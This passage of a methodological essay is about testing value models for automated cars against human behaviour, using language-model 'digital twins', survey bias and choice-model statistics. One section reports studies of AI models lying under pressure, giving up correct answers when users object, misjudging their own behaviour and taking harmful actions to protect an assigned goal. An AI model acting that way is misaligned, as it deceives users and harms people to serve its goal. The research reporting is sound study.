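Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a simulation can score well while capturing little about individuals. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Most people are fairly close to the average, so a simulation that gives only the average will usually be close too. In four data sets, language models explained 2% to 11% of the variation in the deviations, and predicting the average human answer for everybody was more accurate in all four. Where people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation in the deviations was stable, so most of it was not noise. The plain vaccine model also had the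 weakness found in the language models.

Park and colleagues may have had more success with individual attitudes because of the questions they asked. Ahn and colleagues found that models picked up far more about individuals on questions about government policies than on others. The General Social Survey covers politics and religion, which also come up in the interviews and surveys behind the simulations. Few people's records contain anything about how they would weigh a child's trauma against a red light.

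A goal function with one set of weights for everybody needs only averages, but the twins' averages were also off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as inaccurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. Adding more twins would not reduce the error the way asking more people would, because the twins share the language model's biases.

The evidence on trade-offs is also discouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes research in which a standard GPT model's estimates of what people would pay for product features were often inaccurate or even had the wrong sign. After the model was trained on human choices about the same kind of product, its estimates had the right sign and roughly the right size. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), researchers fitted a regression to simulated survey answers and used it to predict real people's answers, but the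 predictions failed for most of the language models they tried. Attribute weights fitted to simulated people's choices could likewise fail to predict what real people choose.

Researchers can also combine simulated answers with real ones. They question a small group of people, measure how far the simulated average is from the real one, and correct for the difference. This works even if the simulation is poor, but it reduces the number of people needed only if the simulation also tracks differences between individuals. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of r across individuals, the simulation can replace at most a share r² of the human sample, so a correlation of 0.20 would save no more than 4 people in 100. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models and richer records did not reliably reduce the number of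 people needed. But *Synthetic Personalities* reports that pooling simulated and real choices improved efficiency by 25% to 80% in two choice experiments.

### Who gets the kidney?

Language models can closely match people's average moral judgments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a comparison in which an early model's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. But it finds that agreement drops when small wording changes alter a scenario's meaning.

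Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, looked at choices as well as judgments. They told 12 language models to answer as participants in a study about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient had a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. People rated that patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.42 on a five-point scale, and the models rated it at 4.43. Yet most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose to decide at random. Letting the models reason at length brought their judgments of responsibility closer to people's, but not their choices.

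A researcher who compared only the judgments would have thought the models were excellent stand-ins. In a simulated version of the car survey, a similar reluctance could make the weight for a victim's responsibility far too small. Digital twins might do better, because these models had no records of real people to imitate. The human participants also answered written scenarios, so even a perfect match would not have shown what people do with a real kidney.

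### Simulating what people say

The main objection to using simulated people to detect hypothetical bias is that the simulation may share the bias. Before the charity sale described earlier, nearly twice as many students predicted that they would buy a daffodil as actually bought one. A simulation that perfectly reproduced their questionnaire answers would overestimate sales, and so would a good model fitted to the same answers, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

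The usual tests of simulations would not detect this error. The studies that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews typically compare simulated answers with polls, surveys and choice experiments. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports a close match with 57 surveys about personal care products, but those surveys measured whether people intended to buy, not whether they did. One prompt given to the language model in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) includes the words "You are NOT making a real decision".

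Describing the scene in more detail might help, since it brought people's answers about electric shocks closer to their behaviour. But language models seem to imitate people under pressure poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared how real and simulated customers dealt with an AI customer-service agent. The simulated customers were too polite, volunteered everything the agent needed and never became truly frustrated. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real customers and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. Since the simulations failed to reproduce customers' frustration, there is little reason to trust them to reproduce a driver's fear.

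Defenders of the method can reply that language models also learn from accounts of what people did, and that researchers can train them on behaviour directly. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' choices in the games. Its average error fell to 0.24, but it gave nearly everybody the same answer. Such a model might be good enough for a goal function that needs only averages. However, researchers have hardly any data on whom drivers protect when they cannot avoid harm. With such data, they could test the goal function directly, without a simulation.

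A fair test of whether simulated people can detect hypothetical bias would need an unpublished experiment with both a hypothetical and a real version. The results of published experiments, such as the mouse experiment, may already be in a language model's training data.

### Models that answer one way and act another

A second reason for caution is that language models' answers often don't match what they do. The studies below tested models as themselves, not as simulated people, so they bear only indirectly on simulated drivers. But they show how much a model's choice can depend on the way a researcher asks for it.

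In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models how often they would do things like lie under pressure or drop a correct answer when a user objected, then measured what the models did. They ran three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. The correlation between the models' estimates and their behaviour was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about AI agents in general predicted the models' behaviour just as well (0.28). The models also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

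Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same kind of logit model as the car survey. They had language models make medical diagnoses or defer the decision, and used these choices to estimate how heavily each model weighted a missed illness relative to a false alarm. They also asked the models to state these weights. The stated weights matched 24% to 60% of the decisions, depending on the model and the question, while the fitted weights matched 61% to 82%. The fitted weights had an advantage because the researchers had derived them from those decisions.

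The gap between answers and actions can also depend on the format. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 94 conflicts in which it could achieve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They presented the same conflicts in six ways:

| Format | Harmful choices or actions |
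|---|---|
| Picks one of two labelled options | 38% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 48% |
| Carries out the action with a software tool | 74% |
| Works through a mailbox, with the facts and the harmful action spelled out | 45% |
| Same mailbox, but has to work out which action would help | 25% |
| Same mailbox, but also has to find the facts | 3% |

In 84% of the runs behind the 3% figure, the model neither took the harmful action nor declined it, so the figure does not mean that the model usually refused. The same problem affects the simulator study in which drivers may never have noticed the empty path.

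Many studies of the gap between models' stated values and their actions are lenient about what counts as an action. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with their choices in concrete scenarios, and called those choices revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios were still hypothetical. In their own experiments, 20 models had to start work on whichever task they chose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the measured gap also depends on whether models may give neutral answers. When neutral answers were allowed in concrete scenarios, many models chose "depends" or "equal preference" so often that the link between their choices and their stated values disappeared or reversed.

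People and language models show similar gaps between the values they report and the choices they make. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared values on a questionnaire with choices in everyday scenarios, and found an average correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for language models. But the two gaps may have different causes, and choices may depart from reported values in different directions, so researchers can't use one gap to measure the other.

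### Finding cases worth testing on people

Simulated people are more useful for deciding what to ask real ones. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its simulation correctly predicted which of two groups would score higher on a survey question 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. When Park and colleagues repeated five experiments with simulated people, the simulations exaggerated the effects about fivefold but were good at predicting which would be larger. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) concludes that simulations cannot replace human experiments, but may help researchers explore conditions that are hard to study if they check the simulations against human data.

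The car survey had a pilot study with ten people. The average answer of about that many people would be as accurate as the average from the digital twins, so a simulated pilot might have found the same problems with the design. It could also have covered thousands of pairs of outcomes instead of a few dozen, including the pairs the main survey left out, which compared a severe injury with a minor one.

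Researchers could then show real people the pairs on which the simulated people rejected the goal function's choice. They should add some pairs chosen at random, because simulated people disagree with each other too little, and real people may be divided over a pair that simulated people mostly agree on. Ahn and colleagues found that in the data from Peng and colleagues' studies, simulated answers to a typical question varied only 63% as much as human answers.

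## Should a model of values match what people do under pressure?

In the mouse experiment, only half as many students let the five mice suffer as the survey had suggested, and it is natural to conclude that the survey was wrong. Most tests of survey answers rest on the same assumption, that when an answer and a real choice differ, the real choice is the correct one. The argument for this has three steps:

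1. A model that guides a machine should represent what people value.
2. Choices that cost something show what people value better than choices that cost nothing.
3. So a model that fails to predict costly choices is wrong.

What people give up or risk for something can show how strongly they want it. In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of a man who pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, so such tickets lose money on average. If he knows the odds and buys one anyway, winning must matter to him about 1,000 times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. Similarly, somebody who risks their life to escape a government that has barred them from university must want an education very much. Choices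 like these are much better evidence of how strongly people want something than ticking "very important" in a survey.

A high-stakes choice is informative about a person's values only if the person takes the stakes into account. A driver who swerves to avoid a shape in the road and hits an unseen cyclist never weighed the cyclist's safety against anything. The swerve may have been only a reflex, in which case it shows nothing about how the driver values cyclists.

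Researchers can also test a model against real choices that people made without hurry or panic. The Swiss voters who decided on citizenship applications had time to think, and their votes changed people's lives.

### What does a choice reveal?

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen describes a circularity in inferring values from choices. In the theory of revealed preference, a person who picks x over y prefers x by definition, and the person's "utility" is just a number that is higher for x. Anybody who chooses consistently therefore maximises their own utility, whether egoist, altruist or political militant. The theory can still fail, because people may choose inconsistently, but Sen points out that inconsistency is hard to identify because people like variety and their tastes change. A theorist who saw only the choices in the electric-shock experiment would say that the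 people who reversed their decision to share out the pain were inconsistent or had changed their preferences.

Sen argues that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because researchers have evidence besides choices about what people want, such as what they say, and too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one.

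According to a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), economists expect a single ranking of preferences to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think should be done and describe what they actually do. These can easily differ. For example, a man might run a red light because he is late for work, even though he risks a fine, hates driving like this and thinks the police should stop people who do it. Weights fitted to his driving would describe his behaviour but misrepresent his interests, his welfare and his view of what should be done.

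Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions that get in the way of rational choice. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thinks society should count true preferences. On this view, a model that failed to predict a driver's panicked swerve could still be right about the driver's values.

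Nobody can observe true preferences, so a researcher could dismiss any inconvenient choice as a mistake. Harsanyi limits this risk by insisting that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. An expert may say that somebody is acting against their own deeper wishes, but may not replace those wishes with ones the expert considers better.

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call preferences that represent a person's actual interests "normative". They list five conditions that make choices a poor guide to these preferences: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing, and costs and benefits that fall at different times.

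The evidence comes mostly from personal finance. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement plan, 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The change in paperwork probably didn't alter how much people cared about their old age. Experience also affects what people do. People with new credit cards pay about four times as much in fees as experienced cardholders, and each time somebody pays a fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third.

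A driver in an emergency meets at least three of the conditions, because staying in lane is the default, the situation is complicated, and hardly anybody has learned from previous fatal dilemmas. But respondents to the car survey also faced a complicated task and probably had no experience of such crashes, so the survey's main advantage is that they had to choose actively.

Delay causes a different problem, because it can make a person's real choices contradict each other. Beshears and colleagues describe somebody who counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Well in advance, the effort counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so the person plans to do it. When the time comes, the effort counts as 4 and the benefit still as 3, so they put it off. Similarly, a driver might pay for a speed limiter on Sunday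 and switch it off on Monday morning. Both choices are real and the driver gives something up in each, so a rule that such choices reveal values can't determine which of them expresses what the driver values.

### When calm answers are wrong

The answers people give when calm may be flattering, and economists have traditionally ignored them because they have no consequences for the person answering. Beshears and colleagues agree that researchers can't take these answers at face value, but think it would be strange to ignore them when working out what people want. In the United States, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed during the previous year, stopping for at least a day. These attempts suggest that many of them were sincere, even though they still smoked.

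People who answer calmly can also lack relevant knowledge. In their introduction, Sen and Williams argue that something can be valuable to people who don't desire it, for instance because they lack experience or society has taught them not to want it. Somebody who has never seen a serious injury may underestimate how bad it is, just as people with an arm in lukewarm water underestimated the pain of the cold. If they choose differently when faced with a real victim, the emotion may have made them aware of something that the survey left out.

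This is a problem for Harsanyi's definition, which requires both complete information and clear thinking. People who have never harmed anybody lack part of the information, and by the time they are about to harm someone, they may not be thinking clearly. Asking them afterwards might not solve the problem, because even a recent memory of the ice water made little difference to people's judgments.

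Whether emotion improved or distorted a choice depends partly on what the person thinks of it later. Suppose a student says in a survey that she wouldn't press a button to help five mice, but presses it when she sees them. If she says a week later that she hadn't understood how frightened they would look and would do the same again, the experience corrected her answer. If she says that she panicked and wishes she had done nothing, her survey answer was the better guide. People tend to defend what they have done, so her later opinion isn't conclusive, but it is evidence that the choice alone can't provide.

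### What would I do, and what should the car do?

"What people value" can mean at least three things, which the argument so far has not separated. Suppose a car must kill either its passenger or several pedestrians. A researcher can ask people what they would do if they were driving, what would be the right thing for them to do, and what an automated car should do. Somebody might answer that they would save themselves, that they ought to sacrifice themselves, and that a car should minimise deaths. These answers don't contradict each other, and none is a failed attempt at another, because they answer different questions.

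Studies often compare moral judgments with actions. The mouse experiment used ratings of what was appropriate to predict what people did, and some virtual-reality studies compare judgments on paper with actions in a headset. When the judgments and actions differ, part of the difference may arise because judging what is appropriate is a different question from deciding what to do.

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

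In the third survey, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral. But they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect its passengers at all costs. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. The version that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a car to buy.

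All the answers in these surveys were hypothetical, and nobody bought a car. The surveys show that people answered two questions differently, but they cannot show whether people who praise sacrifice then act selfishly, so they cannot measure hypothetical bias.

People can also endorse one rule and act on another without being hypocrites. Suppose that ten times a year in a town, a car must kill either its only passenger or ten pedestrians, and that every resident is equally likely to be any of the people involved. If all cars protect their passengers, 100 people die each year. If all cars minimise deaths, 10 people die, so everybody's risk is a tenth as high. Yet any one resident can reduce their own risk further by buying a car that protects them, while nearly all the added danger falls on others. A self-interested resident could therefore vote for a rule that cars minimise deaths and still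 buy one that protects its passenger. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma.

Harsanyi distinguishes two kinds of utilitarian. One chooses the best action while taking everybody else's behaviour as given, and the other chooses the best rule for everybody who will follow it. A car's software resembles a rule, because a manufacturer may install the same program in a million cars. A driver's action in one accident, or a customer's choice of one car, is therefore a poor test of what people want the program to be.

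People can also approve of a rule without wanting it made law. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether the law should enforce such sacrifices, average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, though it was higher for automated cars than for human drivers. The median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warn that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could lead to more deaths than it prevents if it slowed the adoption of a safer technology. They also note that they recorded these attitudes at the very beginning of a public debate and that the attitudes might not last. A regulator would want to know what people will buy in order to predict a policy's effects, but what the policy should be is a separate question.

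### Judging from the outside

In their comparison of drawings and animations, Gros and colleagues asked participants what an automated vehicle should do, never what they would do themselves. The researchers wanted judgments from people with no personal stake, which is also why they avoided headsets. They compare this position to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing their place in it.

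Judging a road scene as an observer only partly recreates Rawls's veil of ignorance, because participants still know who they are. A student who cycles everywhere knows that they are more likely to be hit by the car than to be riding in it, and that they won't be 80 for a long time. Telling participants that they have an equal chance of being anybody in the scene would come closer to Rawls's idea. Observers also learn less about what the outcomes are like for those involved, which is why Aliman and Kester wanted people to experience situations before scoring them. People can be both informed and impartial if they first experience a scene from several positions and then judge it as observers.

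The observer's position is also the most common one. Few people will ever be in a crash where the car's software determines who is harmed, but millions will read about one and decide whether they trust the manufacturer. Białek and colleagues defended hypothetical dilemmas on similar grounds, although Bostyn and colleagues reply that people face such dilemmas more often than this suggests, since even a white lie is a small wrong done for a greater good.

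Outside judgments matter, which weakens the case for using drivers' behaviour as the standard, but survey answers can still be wrong. People can judge an imaginary crash differently from a real one, and a similar difference appeared among the quiz contestants who stood to lose their winnings. Researchers could compare what people say the car should have done in a described accident with what they say about a similar one that actually happened.

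### Preferences that a car may not follow

Even a perfect model of what people value might contain preferences that a machine should ignore. Harsanyi, who wanted to base morality on people's preferences, excluded those arising from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however rational and well informed the person was. Sen and Williams raise a similar problem about rights. A man may not want to read a certain book, and may care even more that a woman he knows doesn't read it, but the strength of his wish doesn't give him a say over her reading. A passenger may pay a great deal for a car that endangers others to protect its owner, but being willing to pay that much doesn't justify putting pedestrians at risk.

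Germany has set such limits for automated driving. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of experts led by a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules. For unavoidable accidents, they strictly prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

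The ban on offsetting victims may be consistent with the permission to reduce injuries. A general program can lower everybody's risk before anyone knows who will be in danger, while offsetting means deciding that a particular person should die for others. Residents of the town with ten accidents a year might accept a general program in advance because it would lower the risk for each of them.

The goal function fitted to the Dutch survey would break the German rule about personal features. In critical cases, harming somebody who has lived a full life has a weight of 0.00, and harming a child −1.30. If two outcomes differ only in this respect, the model predicts that about 79% of people would spare the child, and a car using the model would do so every time. The German rules would forbid this even if evidence showed that every driver in the country swerved towards the older person.

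The commission's rule applies only once harm is unavoidable. The commission seems to allow more discretion in ordinary driving, where it wants cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. A car could therefore give a wheelchair user more space on a narrow road without breaking the rule.

The commission notes in another rule that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully under German law but may not be culpable. Courts make such judgments afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and the commission argues that nobody can readily turn them into instructions for a machine. Forgiving a frightened driver is different from recommending what the driver did. The people who write a car's software have months to think, so they can't claim they had no time.

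### Choosing a benchmark

Which real choices a model should match depends on what it is for.

| What the model should represent | Suitable benchmark | What a mismatch with emergency behaviour would mean |
|---|---|---|
| What drivers will do | Choices under the same time limits, risks and stress | The model is wrong |
| What people value for themselves | Real choices by informed, experienced people, which they still endorse later | Somebody needs to find out why |
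| What people want cars to do | Decisions about rules that will apply to everybody, and judgments of real incidents | Little on its own |
| What a car may do | Legal and ethical limits | Nothing |

An automated car may need a model that predicts what the human drivers around it will do, and that model should be tested against real reactions such as panicked swerves. An ethical goal function is mainly meant to express what people want cars to do, within legal limits. If drivers in a simulator behave differently, that alone is not enough reason to reject the function, but the difference should not be dismissed. If drivers choose differently because they can see a child's distress, the survey may have given distress too little weight, but if they didn't notice that the next lane was empty, the weights can stay as they are.

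Sometimes the benchmarks will conflict even after researchers have explained the differences. Beshears and colleagues suggest that when measures of people's real interests conflict, a government should leave the choice to individuals. That works for pensions, but a pedestrian can't choose how another person's car will behave in an accident. The car's software will respond in some way, so somebody has to choose a rule for it even while the benchmarks still conflict.

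## How can an elicited model be tested against behaviour?

Aliman and Kester planned two checks for ethical goal functions, one before a machine goes into use and one afterwards. Neither check compares an elicited model with what people actually do, so a full test needs further steps.

### Feelings before deployment, satisfaction afterwards

Before deployment, Aliman and Kester want people to experience possible future events as films, immersive audio stories or, later, virtual reality. Researchers would track how pleasant or unpleasant each person felt from moment to moment and add up the readings:

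U_sim(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt, with t running from t₀ to T

The simulation runs from t₀ to T and shows a situation s, an action a and its outcome s′. Iₙ(t) is how person n feels at time t, positive if the feeling is pleasant and negative if it is unpleasant. If one viewer of a 30-second film stays at −2 throughout and another at +1, their feelings summed over time total −60 + 30 = −30. A researcher could then check whether the goal function ranks events in the same order as these totals.

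Aliman and Kester doubt that observed choices are a good enough guide, because biases can lead people to choose things they won't enjoy. Their formula therefore tests a goal function against experience. This standard is awkward for a car. A longer film gives a larger total even if the feeling is the same, so researchers would have to use films of equal length. Feelings can also differ from moral judgments. A passenger may feel relaxed while the car speeds through a quiet village and irritated while it waits for a slow pedestrian, but still think the car should slow down and wait.

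Once the machine is in use, Aliman and Kester would judge the goal function by a measure society had agreed on before anyone set the weights. Their examples include well-being and public satisfaction with the AI systems over time. Fixing the measure in advance stops a manufacturer from later picking whichever statistic looks best.

The results would feed into regular updates of the function. Gros and colleagues call this process the Socio-Technological Feedback (SOTEF) Loop and divide it into four connected loops. The Design Loop turns people's preferences into rules for the car, and the Governance Loop keeps those rules within legal and moral limits. The Development Loop builds and verifies the system, and the Operation Loop manages it on the road and feeds problems back to the other three.

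So far, Gros and colleagues have published only the early steps: choosing attributes, comparing drawings with animations and fitting weights to survey answers. The summary of Gros's dissertation mentions no test of the fitted function in a simulation or against behaviour, and presents the loop as a foundation for further research.

If people in the planned simulation test kept disagreeing with the car's decisions over responsibility or legality, Gros and colleagues would consider adding attributes to the function or letting existing ones interact. But the test would also explain each decision, and a good explanation can persuade people to accept a bad decision. To check for this, the researchers could show half the participants the opposite decision with an equally careful explanation. If both groups approved of what they saw, their approval would be weak evidence for the function.

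### New people and new scenes

Researchers can begin with an easier test that needs only a questionnaire, checking whether the model predicts answers that were not used to fit it. Otherwise, a model can score well by learning quirks of the answers it was fitted to. Gros and colleagues report an accuracy of about 70% for early, middle and late tasks alike, but only 63.8% in cross-validation. One likely reason for the gap is that the higher figure comes from answers used to fit the model.

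This cross-validation reused the same people and tasks. In a stricter test, researchers would fit the model to one group's answers to one set of scenes, then use it to predict a different group's answers to a different set. They should also test it on new people with the original scenes, and on the original people with new scenes, to find the source of any failure. If the model fails only on new scenes, the formula probably combines the attributes wrongly. If it fails only on new people, the first group was probably too small or too unusual.

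The car survey had too few tasks for this. Its full non-critical model has 17 unknowns and 18 comparisons between outcomes, so holding back two tasks would leave fewer comparisons than unknowns. A new survey could spread 100 or more tasks across its participants without asking anybody to answer more than 24.

A model that passes this test can predict what similar people will say about new combinations of attributes. The test can't detect hypothetical bias, because all the answers come from a questionnaire.

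### How good is good enough?

An accuracy figure means little without a lower and an upper reference point. For the lower one, the accuracy of the best single rule, such as "choose the outcome with less psychological damage", is better than that of guessing, which is very easy to beat. Researchers should select the rule using only the answers they fit the model to. If a model with six attributes does no better than one rule, people may be following the rule, or the survey may contain too few tasks on which the rule and the model disagree. Anybody could make this comparison with the car survey's public data.

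The upper reference point is the noise ceiling, which researchers can estimate by asking some questions twice. Suppose people give the same answer both times in 82% of cases. If each person has a preferred answer and gives it with probability p, they repeat themselves either by giving it twice or by slipping twice. The repeat rate r is therefore:

r = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

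If r = 0.82, then p = 0.9, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Even a model that always predicted each person's preferred answer would be right only 90% of the time. In the kidney studies, people changed between 6% and 20% of their answers depending on the pair, so the highest possible accuracy would be roughly 97% for the easiest pairs and 89% for the hardest.

This calculation assumes that everybody is equally likely to slip on every question. If instead nobody slips on half of the questions, and people repeat their answers to the other half only 64% of the time, the overall repeat rate is still 82%, but the ceiling falls to 88%. The calculation also assumes that the two slips are independent. People who remember their first answer and stick to it make the ceiling look too high, so researchers should leave a long time between the repeats.

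A goal function with one set of weights for everybody has a lower ceiling on its accuracy than a model of individuals, because it has to predict the same answer for people who disagree. If 70 people in 100 prefer the first outcome, and everybody gives their preferred answer 90% of the time, then 66% of the answers will be for the first outcome (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and no single set of weights can predict more than 66% of them correctly. A score of 64% would therefore be close to perfect for the shared model, though poor for a model of individuals, which has a ceiling of 90%.

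### From the page to the simulator

If a model predicts hypothetical choices well, researchers can test it harder by using it to predict choices in a driving simulator. Haghani and colleagues suggest simulators for choices that involve no payment, since researchers can't test those by charging real money. They also suggest surveying people straight after a test drive in an automated car and comparing their answers with those of a control group.

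Transport research has precedents. In *Stated choices and simulated experiences*, Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) studied how people value travel time and reliability by comparing survey answers with choices in a simulator that gave drivers real incentives.

It can be hard to tell what a driver in a simulator has chosen. Hess, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modelling lane changing behaviour in approaches to roadworks* that drivers approaching a closed lane first pick a lane to aim for and then look for a gap. Other traffic may block the move, so a recording shows where the car ended up but not where the driver wanted to go. In a survey, researchers can ask about the plan directly. If the model predicts the plan and the simulator records only the result, the prediction can differ from the recording even if the model's weights are right.

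Researchers also need to compare the weights themselves, because a model can predict most choices correctly and still have one weight badly wrong. The Swait-Louviere test, named after the two researchers who published it in 1993, compares weights while allowing for a difference in scale. For a model with K weights, it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the survey answers and the simulator choices separately. Each fit has a log-likelihood (LL), which is closer to zero the more probable the model makes the choices that people actually made.
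2. Fit one joint model with the same K weights for both settings. Fix the scale at 1 for the survey and estimate it for the simulator, so that all the simulator weights can be larger or smaller by the same factor.
3. Calculate how much worse the joint model fits:

LR = −2 × (LL_joint − (LL_survey + LL_simulator))

The separate models have 2K weights between them, while the joint model has K weights and one extra scale. The difference, K − 1, is the test's degrees of freedom, which determines how large LR is likely to get by chance. With five weights there are four degrees of freedom, and if people weigh things the same way in both settings, LR exceeds 9.49 only about 5% of the time. This assumes the choices are independent, but each participant makes several, so researchers have to allow for that or the test will find differences that aren't there too often.

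The two invented groups described earlier would pass the test. The first has weights of −1 for a broken law and −2 for an injury, and the second has weights of −0.5 and −1, so every weight in the second group is half as large. If the second group's weights were −1 and −0.5 instead, the groups would fail with enough data, because multiplying both of the first group's weights by the same number could not produce the second group's.

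The same test can distinguish tiredness from changing values within one survey. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* (2014) compares people's answers to the first, second and last batches of questions. If only the scale falls, people are probably getting tired. If the ratios between the weights change, people may have started to judge the options differently.

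### What the test can miss

A significant result shows that at least one ratio between the weights differs, but a decision may not depend on that ratio. In *Comparison of Complete Combinatorial and Likelihood Ratio Test*, Ohdoko (2008) analysed choices between flats near two Japanese cities. The log-likelihoods were −307.37 for Kobe, −1,002.04 for Yokohama and −1,367.88 for the joint model, so the likelihood ratio statistic was 116.94 and the test rejected equal weights. Yet the amount people would pay for cleaner air did not differ significantly between the cities. Someone who needed only that amount could have used one city's estimate for the other.

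*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores the possible paths of a car overtaking in traffic and finds that slightly different priorities can change the selected path. Researchers should therefore also run both sets of weights through the same scenes and count how many of the car's decisions change.

Passing the test doesn't prove that two settings are equivalent. In a travel survey, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017) presented names such as "car" and "bus" either as column headings or as an attribute in the table (*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*). The weights did not differ significantly, but people were willing to pay slightly more when the names were headings. The test can also miss a large difference if the sample is small.

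Weights can also differ between settings because different people take part in each. For *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, Saloniki, Malley and colleagues (2019) asked 1,001 people online and 500 in person about social care in England. Initially, 15 of 30 weights differed significantly between the two methods, but only five did after the researchers accounted for differences between the samples, such as education. Similarly, if drivers who volunteer for a simulator differ from people who fill in questionnaires, a gap between the two groups' weights may be due to who took part rather than to how realistic the setting was.

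Using the same people in both settings avoids this problem but creates another. Haghani and colleagues note that people who have made a difficult choice tend to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less. A driver who has just explained on paper why the law matters may then obey it in the simulator. Randomly assigning people to the survey or the simulator deals with both problems but requires more participants.

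### Real choices can mislead too

The next step after the simulator is to test small choices with real consequences. Participants could choose how an automated shuttle should behave and then ride in it, sitting through any delay they had accepted. Residents could also vote on how shuttles in their town should pass cyclists. The vote would closely resemble the survey, as the Swiss citizenship referendums did, and it would be about what people want the vehicles to do.

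Naturalistic driving data come from cameras and sensors that record ordinary journeys, sometimes for months. They help researchers check whether simulator results hold on real roads. For instance, models of how drivers follow the car ahead do not transfer directly from simulators to real traffic.

But road data can also be biased. Suppose drivers pass cyclists more closely when an oncoming car prevents them from pulling out. If the data don't include oncoming traffic, the drivers will seem to care less about cyclists than they do. Economists have the same problem with car sales. Buyers care about a car's style, which is hard to record, and stylish cars may cost more. A model that leaves out style can underestimate how much people dislike high prices.

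Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018) studied such errors in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity* by simulating buyers whose true preferences they knew. They found that the Swait-Louviere test can go wrong in two ways. If the survey and the sales data are biased by the same amount in the same direction, the weights agree and the test detects no problem, although both sets of weights are wrong. And if the real choices come from only a few sets of options, the test can indicate a difference where there is none.

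The second error would be easy to make in a study of traffic. A camera at one junction might film 10,000 drivers, but they would all face much the same road layout and rules. It would be better to film fewer drivers at many different junctions.

Combining the two kinds of data in one model doesn't automatically solve these problems. Survey designers can vary each attribute independently, so survey answers often contain more information about the weights than sales data do. The combined weights may mostly reflect the survey, even if the researcher presents them as based on real behaviour. Helveston and colleagues therefore propose a way to measure how much each source contributes.

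Monitoring after deployment covers people and situations that the earlier tests missed, but the results can be hard to interpret. Satisfaction may rise because fares have fallen, and people who dislike the cars may stop using them and so no longer appear in passenger surveys. A company can introduce a new version of the function in randomly chosen towns first and compare them with the other towns over the same period. It should also survey pedestrians and cyclists, because they share the road with the cars without having chosen to.

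### A worked example with an invented car

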